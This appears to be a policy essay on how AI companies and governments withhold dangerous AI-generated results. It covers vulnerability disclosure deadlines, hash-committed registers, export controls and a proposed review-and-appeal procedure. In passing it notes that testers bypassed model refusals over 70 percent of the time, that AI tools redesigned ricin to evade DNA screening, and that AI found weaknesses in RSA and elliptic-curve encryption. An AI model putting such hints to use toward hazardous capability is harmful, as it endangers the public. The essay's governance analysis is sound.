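Google and the AI company Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November 2026. Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search for flaws, said the old 90-day deadline was based on the assumptions that people wrote the fixes and that others were unlikely to find the same flaw. It argued that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The table combines Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* with Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

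| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline at the end of 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Next changes | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| Full details if the maker fixes the flaw early | At the deadline | Usually 30 days after the fix |

Project Zero no longer gives users an extra 30 days to install fixes before it publishes the details of a flaw. If a maker releases a fix on day 83, users now have a week to install it before the details come out, instead of a month.

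Anthropic's shorter deadline for worse flaws makes sense because the deadline is meant to speed up the fix, which users of badly flawed software need most, even though greater harm justifies longer secrecy in the model. Project Zero uses a single deadline because, it argues, a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic may also give 14 more days to a maker that is making progress, or change a deadline when a fix is unusually complex. Each exception is reasonable, but together they leave Anthropic a great deal of discretion.

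OpenAI announced its own disclosure policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) because it expected AI systems to become better at finding flaws. The September version, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), covers flaws that its staff and AI agents find in other people's software. OpenAI left its timelines open-ended by default, which is closer to the older view that the software's maker should decide when a flaw is disclosed.

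Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws Claude has found in open-source software:

| Stage, up to 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of what Anthropic reported. The rate for real flaws is probably higher, because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check may be false alarms. Maintainers had also had little time to deal with the newest reports.

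Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero gives a much more positive account. She wrote that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. Both accounts can be true, because a project that can fix one well-documented flaw in a month may not be able to fix forty, and Anthropic reported more than twice as many flaws in a year as Project Zero had in its whole history up to July 2025.

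The larger gap is that the deadline starts only when the maintainer receives the report, so a flaw that Anthropic knows about but has not reported has no deadline. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. A second time limit, on the period between confirming a flaw and reporting it to the maintainer, would cover this gap.

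Deadlines have also slipped. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a security company, counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws already overdue. Publishing many unfixed flaws at once could have done serious damage, so the extension may have been right. But maintainers may now expect another, as US agencies did when presidents kept postponing automatic declassification.

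Anthropic's totals also leave out most of the flaws that its models help others find. Through its Glasswing program, Anthropic let organizations that protect critical software use its strongest models for finding flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Confidentiality agreements at first restricted what the partners could share. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reported that Anthropic loosened these agreements in May.

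### Showing outsiders that a secret exists

Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has publicly announced each flaw report within about a week of sending it to the product's maker. The announcement names the maker, the product and the deadline, so outsiders can tell when a flaw is overdue. Willis (2025) wrote that Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, would follow the same policy. Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, includes several flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Google argues that these announcements don't help attackers, who already know that any complex software has flaws.

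Anthropic reveals less at first but makes its later claims easier to check. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short string calculated from a document. The same document always produces the same hash, any change produces a different one, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the document. Publishing the hash therefore commits Anthropic to a particular text without revealing it.

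Suppose Anthropic writes up a flaw in May, publishes the write-up's hash, and releases the full text in September. A reader can calculate the hash of the released text and compare it with the one from May. If they match, the text has not changed. The text includes how serious Claude and any outside firm judged the flaw to be at the time, so Anthropic can't later claim it thought the flaw was minor.

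According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the public list shows only a hash and a date for each flaw before the maintainer knows about it. After the report, the list adds the severity, and it names the project once the disclosure period ends. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. The list had 7,349 entries in November 2026.

Hashes provide only limited proof. The dates come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the hash, so a skeptic would need a copy of the list saved at the time. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders can't tell whether it was a false alarm. Hashes also can't show that the list is complete, because a company can leave a finding out. Hashes don't release any findings, but they give outsiders a numbered list of secrets to ask about, which most people who challenge government secrecy would be glad to have.

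A hash alone also doesn't hide a short secret. If the hidden text is "yes" or "no", anyone can calculate both hashes and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the text before calculating the hash, and to reveal the string with the text.

### When there is no defense, or nobody checks for one

A publication deadline suits software because one company or project can usually fix the flaw, and the threat of publication gives it a reason to hurry. No one has a comparable duty to produce an antidote to a new toxin, and publishing the toxin's sequence when a 90-day deadline expired would endanger people who had no part in the delay.

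The deadline could instead apply to testing whether existing defences work. When researchers withhold a finding of this kind, they could name a laboratory that will receive the material, a date by which it must report the results, and someone who will act on them. If Arnon had handed over the bacteria in May 2012 and the tests had taken as long as they later did, the CDC would have had the results around April 2013, six months before the papers came out. The journal could then have printed the sequence with the papers.

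The condition should also state how much protection is enough, because a holder who waits until everyone is safe will never release the information. A software fix protects only those who install it, and an antitoxin in an American stockpile does little for a patient in a country that has none.

Some knowledge has no foreseeable defence. Nobody expects a countermeasure that would make a hydrogen bomb design harmless, so a promise to release the design "once a defence exists" amounts to permanent secrecy. The holder should say so at the start, because people who expect a release have less reason to press for outside review.

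## Who withholds AI-generated knowledge today, and under what rules

People describe three practices of AI companies as withholding dangerous knowledge: keeping a whole model from the public, making a model refuse certain requests, and holding back a result that a model has already produced. Release dates and appeals need a specific text to publish or review, and only the third practice involves one.

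### Keeping a model from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful to release to the public. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes this as a first, although OpenAI had held back its much weaker GPT-2 for some months in 2019.

Anthropic now offers its strongest model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 1 September 2026). Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work in those fields, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain US organizations can use it.

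Nobody, including the company withholding it, knows everything a withheld model could work out if prompted. A reviewer could decide whether to let more people use the model, but could not go through its knowledge item by item as a declassifier goes through a memo.

The US government has also restricted AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. Three of the department's own advisory opinions had suggested that using software remotely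 was not an export.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's legal authority. DW reported that the department lifted the controls after about three weeks. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the government's dealings with Anthropic "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Officials can lift an improvised restriction quickly, but the people it affects have no end date to plan around.

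### Making a model refuse

The public version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, will review code for security problems and patch them, but it refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that someone can attack a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). When Anthropic's Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it instead passed risky requests to an older model that was not good enough to complete them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

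Some users can get answers that others can't. OpenAI gave a group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions and planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, a program for approved defenders. The testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations, Fortune (2026) reported.

If the public version of a model refuses an engineer's request for an exploit, the exploit may not exist anywhere. A tester with full access who makes the same request may have a working exploit the same day, which she can then report, publish or keep. Until then, an outsider has nothing to request, and no one can set an end date for withholding the exploit.

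Rules about what an AI model should refuse do exist, and they work much like a classification guide because they settle a whole topic in advance. The US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Anthropic's models and drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development, which Anthropic used to build a filter. In tests, the filter caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The test prompts were synthetic, so real users' queries may be harder to classify.

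People can also get around refusals. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* cites research in which professional testers got past models' defenses more than 70 percent of the time. A company that relies on refusals alone therefore makes an answer harder to get but does not keep it secret.

### Publishing results without the model

OpenAI has released mathematical results while withholding the models that produced them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that on 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions an earlier disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, which the company found while evaluating another unreleased model and shared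 in May.

Publication quickly exposed errors. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Outsiders cannot check a withheld result, so a company may guard one for years without knowing it is wrong.

Mathematicians can check OpenAI's published proofs without access to the model, but they can't check the company's account of how the model found them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT said people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI is working on releasing the model but has given no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated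 Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

OpenAI also chose what to publish. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts contain the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It released statistics on how many problems it had tried, but readers can't tell from a total why a particular answer is missing. The model may have failed, or OpenAI may have considered the answer minor or dangerous.

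Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, noticed that AI companies had published a lot of mathematics but nothing related to cryptography. He thought they were probably hiding their cryptography papers or selling them to the government. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Times, quotes him along with Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist. When a reporter asked Scholze whether AI laboratories might already have made discoveries that threatened cryptography, he said he feared so.

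### Weaknesses in the encryption people use

In early December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they were withholding results about encryption. Their experts had found mathematical weaknesses in some encryption methods while testing unreleased models, according to *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* from the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were not publishing their methods or the timelines of new findings. They had promptly informed the US government and were consulting it on what to publish and when.

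This is an example of withheld AI-generated knowledge. In ČT24's account, the companies promised to act responsibly and quickly but named no date or event that would end the secrecy.

Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged organizations to replace their encryption sooner. According to Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*, eight technology companies supported the advice. One was Cloudflare, an internet security company. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he had been briefed and could not yet give all the details. Asked what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." RSA is the method that GCHQ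 invented in secret and academics rediscovered in 1977.

There is a good case for this secrecy, because publishing an attack could expose everyone who has not yet replaced the affected methods. Banks, governments and ordinary users depend on these methods, and replacing them takes years. The US standards institute, NIST, finished the first replacements in 2024, but many organizations have yet to install them. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, said that the change was going slowly and that the original target of 2032 would be hard to meet, according to Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός από Guardian και Axios* (2026).

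The partial warning also has drawbacks. Organizations that can't see the weakness must guess which systems to replace first, and Prince's answer covers much of the internet. Attackers have learned roughly where to look, which makes the announcement a mild example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Even before the companies confirmed anything, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told The Guardian that, based on several credible sources, he was almost certain AI models had made important progress on mathematical problems connected with encryption.

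Rediscovery also looks likely. The two companies appeared together in one statement, and if each found the same weakness separately, a third laboratory with a similar model could probably find it too. Secrecy would then mainly allow time to replace the encryption, so the companies would have reason to review the secrecy every few months instead of every few years.

The government's role worries me more. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, so it can benefit when a weakness stays unpublished. The Oxford mathematician Marcus du Sautoy said before the companies' announcement that anyone who had broken the encryption would do best to keep quiet and use it to gain access. The NSA's advice to hurry suggests that its staff who protect communications have had a say, at least for American systems. Outsiders still can't tell whether the agency has asked for any delay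 in publication, or why.

Anthropic had published similar work in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use at the time. The two cases fit a sensible rule of publishing a weakness if nobody yet depends on the broken method and waiting if many people do.

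### Which rules cover a company's result

The table applies the main American rules to a result that a company produced with its own model.

| Rule | Covers the result if | Secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | The government owns or controls it, or produced or commissioned it | On a set date or event, usually within 25 years |
| Atomic Energy Act | It meets the definition of Restricted Data | When an authorized official releases the topic |
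| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent on it | After one year, unless an agency renews the order |
| Export controls | It is controlled technical information and would go to a foreign person | When the government lifts the control, though it can license a transfer sooner |
| Company policy | The company holds it | When the company decides |

OpenAI and Anthropic found the encryption weaknesses themselves, so reporting the weaknesses to the government probably did not bring them under the executive order. Officials could still classify their own assessment of the weaknesses and any further tests that an agency paid the companies to run. The distinction between a company's own work and work done by or for the government will matter more as AI companies work with the national laboratories that developed the atomic bomb. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI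 Partnerships* describes this trend.

An outsider would have more ways to challenge the secrecy if the government classified the result. She could name the document in a review request and eventually appeal to ISCAP. She has no such right against a company, which can decline to reply.

The Invention Secrecy Act is even easier to avoid, because a company that keeps a result to itself has no reason to apply for a patent on it. If the company did seek a patent on an AI-designed radar coating, for example, it would face the same renewable secrecy orders as any other inventor.

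A newer executive order, of 2 June 2026, concerns AI models directly. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials must develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, set a threshold for "covered frontier models", and design a voluntary framework through which developers can find out whether a model meets that threshold. Testing a model's capabilities is useful for deciding on its release, but it is a poor way to track a particular result, because a model that falls below the threshold could already have found a serious weakness.

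Company disclosure policies also fit the encryption case badly. Their deadlines for software flaws start when the maker receives a report, but RSA has no single maker. Thousands of companies have built it into their products, and none of them can fix it for the others.

### Does "born secret" cover an AI system's output?

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act may well cover nuclear weapons information that a model writes. Restricted Data is secret however anyone arrived at it, so a model's output could break the law even if it only combines public facts. The government used the same argument against *The Progressive*, accepting that the underlying science was public but objecting to how Howard Morland had combined the ideas. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government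 classified his work.

Under this reading, what counts as secret may depend on how the company releases the model. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company can filter its answers, and perhaps only the answers are secret. If anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and extract nuclear information from them, the weights may have been secret from the moment the information went in. A developer could publish Restricted Data without knowing it and be unable to withdraw the copies already downloaded.

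The Act's criminal penalties apply only to someone who intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's warnings about nuclear risks could help show that it had reason to believe this. Anthropic published such a warning in 2024. If courts agreed, companies would have an incentive to say less about their models' dangers, and outsiders would then know even less about what the companies withhold.

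The contrary argument rests on the Constitution. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects text that people use language models to create, although it gives the models no rights of their own. They also argue that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Their argument is about research on AI, and they treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying such research, so they do not deny that the Act can cover a nuclear weapon design.

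The two positions are compatible, because an answer can meet the definition of Restricted Data and a court can still refuse to stop its publication. The *Progressive* case settled neither question. The government would have the best chance of blocking a detailed, working design that was not already public, and the least chance of blocking a summary of textbooks.

Practice may also be milder than the doctrine, because the Energy Department has to issue a written decision to classify privately generated information. The department has done so at least twice, according to a correction by the Federation of American Scientists, for a uranium enrichment process called SILEX and for a similar laser technology. If it followed the same procedure for AI output, someone in the government would have to see the output first, so a company that kept the output private might never receive a classification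 decision.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process that small developers can use, because private conversations with officials work only for a few large companies. They also wonder whether restricting information is still the right approach. They suggest that if an ordinary person can get a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to focus on the later steps toward a weapon.

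### Export controls and state laws

Export controls cover far more subjects than the Atomic Energy Act, including technical information about weapons and about many civilian technologies with military uses. The definitions depend on what the information contains, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security reports that the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, and every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of defense equipment. Nobody built the items to check whether the answers were accurate.

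The article argues that when a foreign user gets such an answer from a model on a company's servers, the company is the exporter, because it decides who has access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability doesn't depend on fault, so a company may be liable even if the user tricked the model. When the article appeared, the agencies had issued no authoritative guidance on these questions.

These rules also affect results that never leave the company, because showing controlled information to a foreign employee can count as an export. Both sets of rules exempt public information, but an answer written for one person doesn't qualify. A company could therefore need a license to ask one foreign expert to check a result, which discourages outside review that might show the secrecy was unnecessary.

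American states, including New York and California, have begun passing laws to regulate the most advanced models (Pillsbury 2026), but their power over nuclear information may be limited. Zhang and Henderson discuss a 2024 California bill, never enacted, that would have made developers liable if a model's information led to mass casualties. They warn that the Atomic Energy Act may already give the federal government exclusive authority over the nuclear part of that subject. A state law requiring companies to list the nuclear results they withhold could face the same objection. The objection is much weaker for software, biology or encryption, which the Act doesn't cover.

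### An advisory group without power

The closest thing to an outside reviewer of AI results is the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. In September 2026 OpenAI asked several mathematicians to join an external advisory council, and they set up this independent group instead, according to *Ведущие математики создали независимую группу для работы с ИИ-компаниями* (2026), a Russian news report. Its members are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts its website. The group cannot make decisions for OpenAI or any other company.

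The group advises OpenAI on how to check results and coordinate their release. Its main strength is that its members can offer unsolicited advice and make it public. But ABC Color's *OpenAI dice que su IA resolvió más cien problemas de larga data* (2026) reported that OpenAI specified the group would not advise it on the pace of the company's internal progress in mathematics.

The group, which could only make requests, urged companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power used. OpenAI drew on this advice for its October release. But Engadget reported that OpenAI left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem, and International Business Times reported that it did not name the model.

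Public advice is also a poor way to handle a dangerous result. To recommend publishing a new attack on RSA, the mathematicians would need to read it, and they could not explain their reasons in public without revealing some of what the company wanted to hide. ISCAP avoids this problem because its members have security clearances and meet in private. The mathematicians would need similar access, and the company would need to be willing to accept their recommendation.

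## Designing time limits and appeals for withheld AI-generated knowledge

The procedure below is for results that an AI system has already produced and a company or government has decided to keep secret. It assumes that a law or contract obliges the holder to follow it, since a company can change its own policy at any time. It also assumes that an outside panel with security clearances can order the results released or let the holder keep them secret for longer. Parts of each step have been tried on government secrets, software flaws or research data, and the rest are proposals.

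| Step | Precedent | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register the item | Public lists of software flaws, some sealed with hashes | Sealed reasons and a review date for every item |
| 2. Sort it by what would end the hazard | Separate French rules for weapon designs; ISCAP's approval of exemptions | The panel approves every "persistent" label |
| 3. Set reviews and triggers | Yearly review of flaws the US government keeps; seven-day limits for flaws under attack | Regular tests of whether public models can reproduce the result |
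| 4. Decide what a missed deadline does | Publication at the deadline; appeal to ISCAP if an agency doesn't answer | Escalation with penalties for catastrophic items |
| 5. Release in stages | Early notices of software flaws; tiered access to a protein study | A date for each stage |
| 6. Allow appeals | Proposals to release nuclear information by topic | A cleared advocate and automatic referral |

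### Step 1: register every withheld item

A holder that decides to withhold a result should have 30 days to write it up. The write-up would contain the result, the model and prompts that produced it, the names of everyone who has seen it, the harm and the good that publication might do, and the date of the first review. The holder would then publish a hash of the write-up, which would let others check later that the text hadn't changed, without revealing the text. It would also give the panel the review date and its reasons for withholding the result.

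Anthropic's list of software flaws shows that this is practical for thousands of items. Anthropic explains that each hash is computed from a document with details such as the flaw's location in the code and the steps to reproduce it. The document has no fields for the reasons for secrecy or a review date. Software flaws hardly need these fields because the same few deadlines apply to all flaws, but chemical and biological results do need them.

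The reasons for withholding knowledge should be specific enough for a stranger to test years later. If the stated reason is "someone with an undergraduate degree could make this nerve agent from chemicals that no supplier monitors" rather than just "dangerous chemistry", a reviewer can check whether suppliers have since started monitoring those chemicals.

If Anthropic edits a write-up, the new text gets a new hash and the old entry stays on the list, marked as withdrawn. An outsider can't tell such an edit from a retraction, so the panel should get an explanation of each withdrawal. The holder also has to remove duplicates. Three of Anthropic's totals fell in November 2026, largely because many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings.

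The public register should also show postponements. When Google Project Zero began listing its reports in July 2025, the list had a column for whether the software's maker had asked for extra time. With withheld AI-generated knowledge, the holder would ask for the extra time, and readers should be able to see which of its deadlines have been postponed.

The company's own access restrictions are probably the best way to find items left out of the register. Staff can't guard a dangerous file without limiting who may open it, so inspectors could compare the list of restricted files with the register and ask about any missing from the register.

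### Step 2: sort items by what would end the hazard

Suppose a company's model produces three results in one month. One is a prediction, based on public photographs, of where a navy will send its ships next spring. Another is an attack on software that runs hospital equipment. The third is an easy way to make a nerve agent. The first hazard fades once the ships have sailed, the second ends when hospitals install a fix, and the third persists.

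| Hazard | Example | First review | If the holder misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades | Ship movements | When the ships arrive, or after one year | Release |
| Ends with a defence | Hospital software | 30 to 90 days after the maker gets the report | Release, unless the panel has marked the item catastrophic |
| Persists | Nerve agent | Two years, or earlier if a trigger occurs | Escalation |

Labeling an item persistent gives the holder the longest secrecy, so the holder will tend to overuse the label. Requiring the panel's approval for that label would help, as requiring ISCAP's approval does for exemptions from automatic declassification. A holder that can't decide between two labels should apply the one with the shorter review interval. This doesn't weaken protection, because reviewers can always extend the secrecy.

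Some items need more than one label. If someone finds an attack on a widely used encryption method, people can protect new messages by switching to another method, but anyone who recorded encrypted messages before the switch could still use the attack to read them. The holder should therefore state which systems and which data the defence has to protect. If a write-up mixes a method with facts about a particular target, the holder should register the two separately so that the facts don't stay secret for decades just because the method does.

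### Step 3: set review dates and triggers

Two years is a long time in AI, so for persistent items the fixed date should be only the latest date for a review, and certain events should bring it forward. The clearest is someone else publishing the result. Project Zero releases its own details at once when this happens. Another is evidence that someone is already using the result. Anthropic aims to publish within seven days if attackers are exploiting a flaw, even if the software's maintainer considers it minor. A new defence should also trigger a review.

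Signs of independent rediscovery are harder to interpret. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports of flaws in its products as in 2023. Because this is a count rather than a rate, some of the increase may just reflect more people sending reports. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found several flaws that maintainers had apparently fixed before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers may have found these flaws themselves or heard about them from someone else. In one case, a group called AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

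Attackers don't send duplicate reports, so their progress is less visible. In November 2026 Google's threat analysts found an exposed server with a tool called exploit_agent, which Infosecurity Magazine described as built to research flaws and turn them into weapons. A discovery like this is a good reason to check the withheld flaws that the tool might find, though it doesn't show that anyone has found a particular one.

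#### The lag of open-weight models

Secrecy protects much less once an open-weight model can produce the withheld result. Anyone can download and run such a model, and its developer can't see what they ask or reliably stop it from answering. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If the same lag applied to a particular result, a company that withheld it for two years might spend the last 20 months guarding something that anyone with the right hardware could produce.

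The figure is too rough to use as a deadline. It is an average over many tests, and the lag differs between tasks. Open models were about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, listed among Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* findings. The average has also changed, as an earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

The lag also usually starts too late. It is measured between models that people outside the company can test, but a withheld result may come from an unreleased model. If the company finds the result in January and releases the model in June, a four-month lag ends in October, nine months after the discovery.

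An open model that matches a closed model from a few months earlier could still be unable to do what the newest closed model can. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculated in June 2026 that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51 on an index of general ability, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

A model with a similar test score won't necessarily make the same discovery either. The company may have needed thousands of attempts, specialist tools or expert help, which would slow reproduction. But once others learn that the result exists, they know where to look. Another AI company with a closed model may also find the result before any open model does.

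Holders should therefore test for reproduction directly. Whenever a clearly stronger open-weight model comes out, staff would give it the original problem, with whatever hints the public already has, on computers without an internet connection. They shouldn't use a rival's online service, because that would show the rival the problem. If the model succeeds, the panel would review the item within 30 days. A failure is weaker evidence, because someone more skilled or patient might have succeeded with the same model.

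Success shouldn't lead to release automatically because, as the withholding model allows, publication can still do harm after rediscovery.

### Step 4: choose what a missed deadline does

Release is the simplest consequence, and the threat of it has worked well on software makers.

Suppose the panel has to complete 200 reviews a year and 2 percent of them run late. Under automatic release, four items a year would become public only because their reviews were late. That is acceptable for old ship movements and usually for software flaws, but not for the nerve agent, because a missed deadline would release information about a chemical weapon.

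Nobody would believe a threat to publish instructions for making a nerve agent when a time limit expires. Officials would extend the deadline at the last minute, as US presidents did with automatic declassification, and holders of the knowledge would soon expect extensions. A milder penalty that officials are willing to impose would put more pressure on holders.

Catastrophic items should go to the panel when their deadline passes. An item might count as catastrophic if publishing it could plausibly kill thousands of people or disable essential services across a country. The panel would have to apply that label when it first sees the item, because a holder that has already missed a deadline has an obvious reason to claim that the item is catastrophic.

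Existing escalation rules are weaker than this. If a software maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic now aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The coordinator can help reach the maintainer, but publication still follows when the time runs out. In US classification, a requester can appeal to ISCAP when an agency doesn't respond, but only if she knows about the document and files in time.

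Referral should be automatic for a catastrophic item. From the day after the missed deadline, the holder could no longer use the result in its products or share it with business partners, though it could still use it to build defences. It would also pay a daily charge to fund the panel. The charge would put little pressure on a government, so if the holder is a government, a named minister should have to sign for each month of delay.

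The panel needs a deadline too, perhaps 90 days. ISCAP's backlog of about 1,200 appeals shows how easily an item could move from one queue to another. If the panel is late, the item should stay secret, but the public register should list it as overdue and a legislative committee with clearances should receive the file.

### Step 5: release in stages

A holder can often publish something useful long before it can safely publish everything. The best precedent comes from protein research. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, but in computer-based studies, researchers at Microsoft and other organizations found that AI tools could redesign proteins such as the poison ricin so that the screening missed them.

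According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers began the project confidentially in late 2023. They spent ten months working with partners on ways to test and repair the screening. They delayed publication until the repairs were widely adopted, and *Science* published the paper in October 2025.

The Tech (2025) reported that the journal had rejected the first version because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. This didn't surprise Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, since the vagueness was meant to keep the wrong people from reproducing it. The solution was to give the sensitive data and code to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), and sort them into tiers by hazard. Scientists who want access must state who they are and what they intend to do. An expert committee decides, and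 successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program, and another trusted organization will take over the data if IBBIS can't continue. A custodian funded by an endowment is better placed to disagree with the company than one that needs a new grant every year. The plan provides for declassification "when risks subside", but Microsoft's account includes no date or test for that.

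For other withheld results, the holder could publish in four stages:

| Stage | What the public learns about the hospital attack |
|---|---|
| Existence | A company holds one result on medical software, with a review date |
| Purpose | The company was testing the security of equipment that hospitals use |
| Defensive findings | Which systems need an update, and how to protect them until then |
| Full content | How the attack works, with the original write-up to check against the hash |

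Each stage of release needs its own date, or release may stop permanently at the second stage. Google has made the last stage automatic for some software flaws. If it pays at least $10,000 for a report submitted from December 2026 on, it will normally publish the report, but no sooner than 30 days after fixing the flaw.

Revealing that something exists can do harm, even if the details are withheld. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about Project Zero's early notices. Willis defended them as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Companies that build the affected software into their own products benefit from the notices because they know to watch for a fix and pass it on to users. If a company announced that it had found an easily made nerve agent, hardly anyone would benefit in that way, and hostile chemists would learn that one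 exists. For such an item, the first stage of disclosure should name only a broad category.

Publishing the defence in the third stage can also reveal the attack held back for the fourth. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so withholding the details afterwards creates "a false sense of secrecy". Before publishing a defence, the holder should give it to a strong model on an isolated computer and ask it to reconstruct the attack. If the model succeeds, publishing the defence in effect publishes the attack too, so the holder should first warn the most exposed users privately.

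Private warnings can leave out people who need them. Before Anthropic let its Glasswing partners share their findings more widely, financial regulators had privately pressed for the change because the program excluded most regulators, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. A register should record who has received an item early, so the panel can ask why others with the same need have not.

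### Step 6: let people appeal without knowing what exists

To file an ordinary appeal, a person has to know what is being withheld. In the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, an agency that disagrees with a decision can appeal, as the ACLU noted, but the software's maker can't. The Department of Energy's rules on nuclear secrets are a better model because they let anyone propose releasing a kind of information without identifying a document.

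Publishing the register's categories could support similar appeals. Suppose a plant scientist reads that a company holds "one to five" persistent results on crop disease. She asks the panel to check whether any of them would help breeders protect wheat. The panel reviews the category and replies within 90 days that it has done so and that any change will appear in the register.

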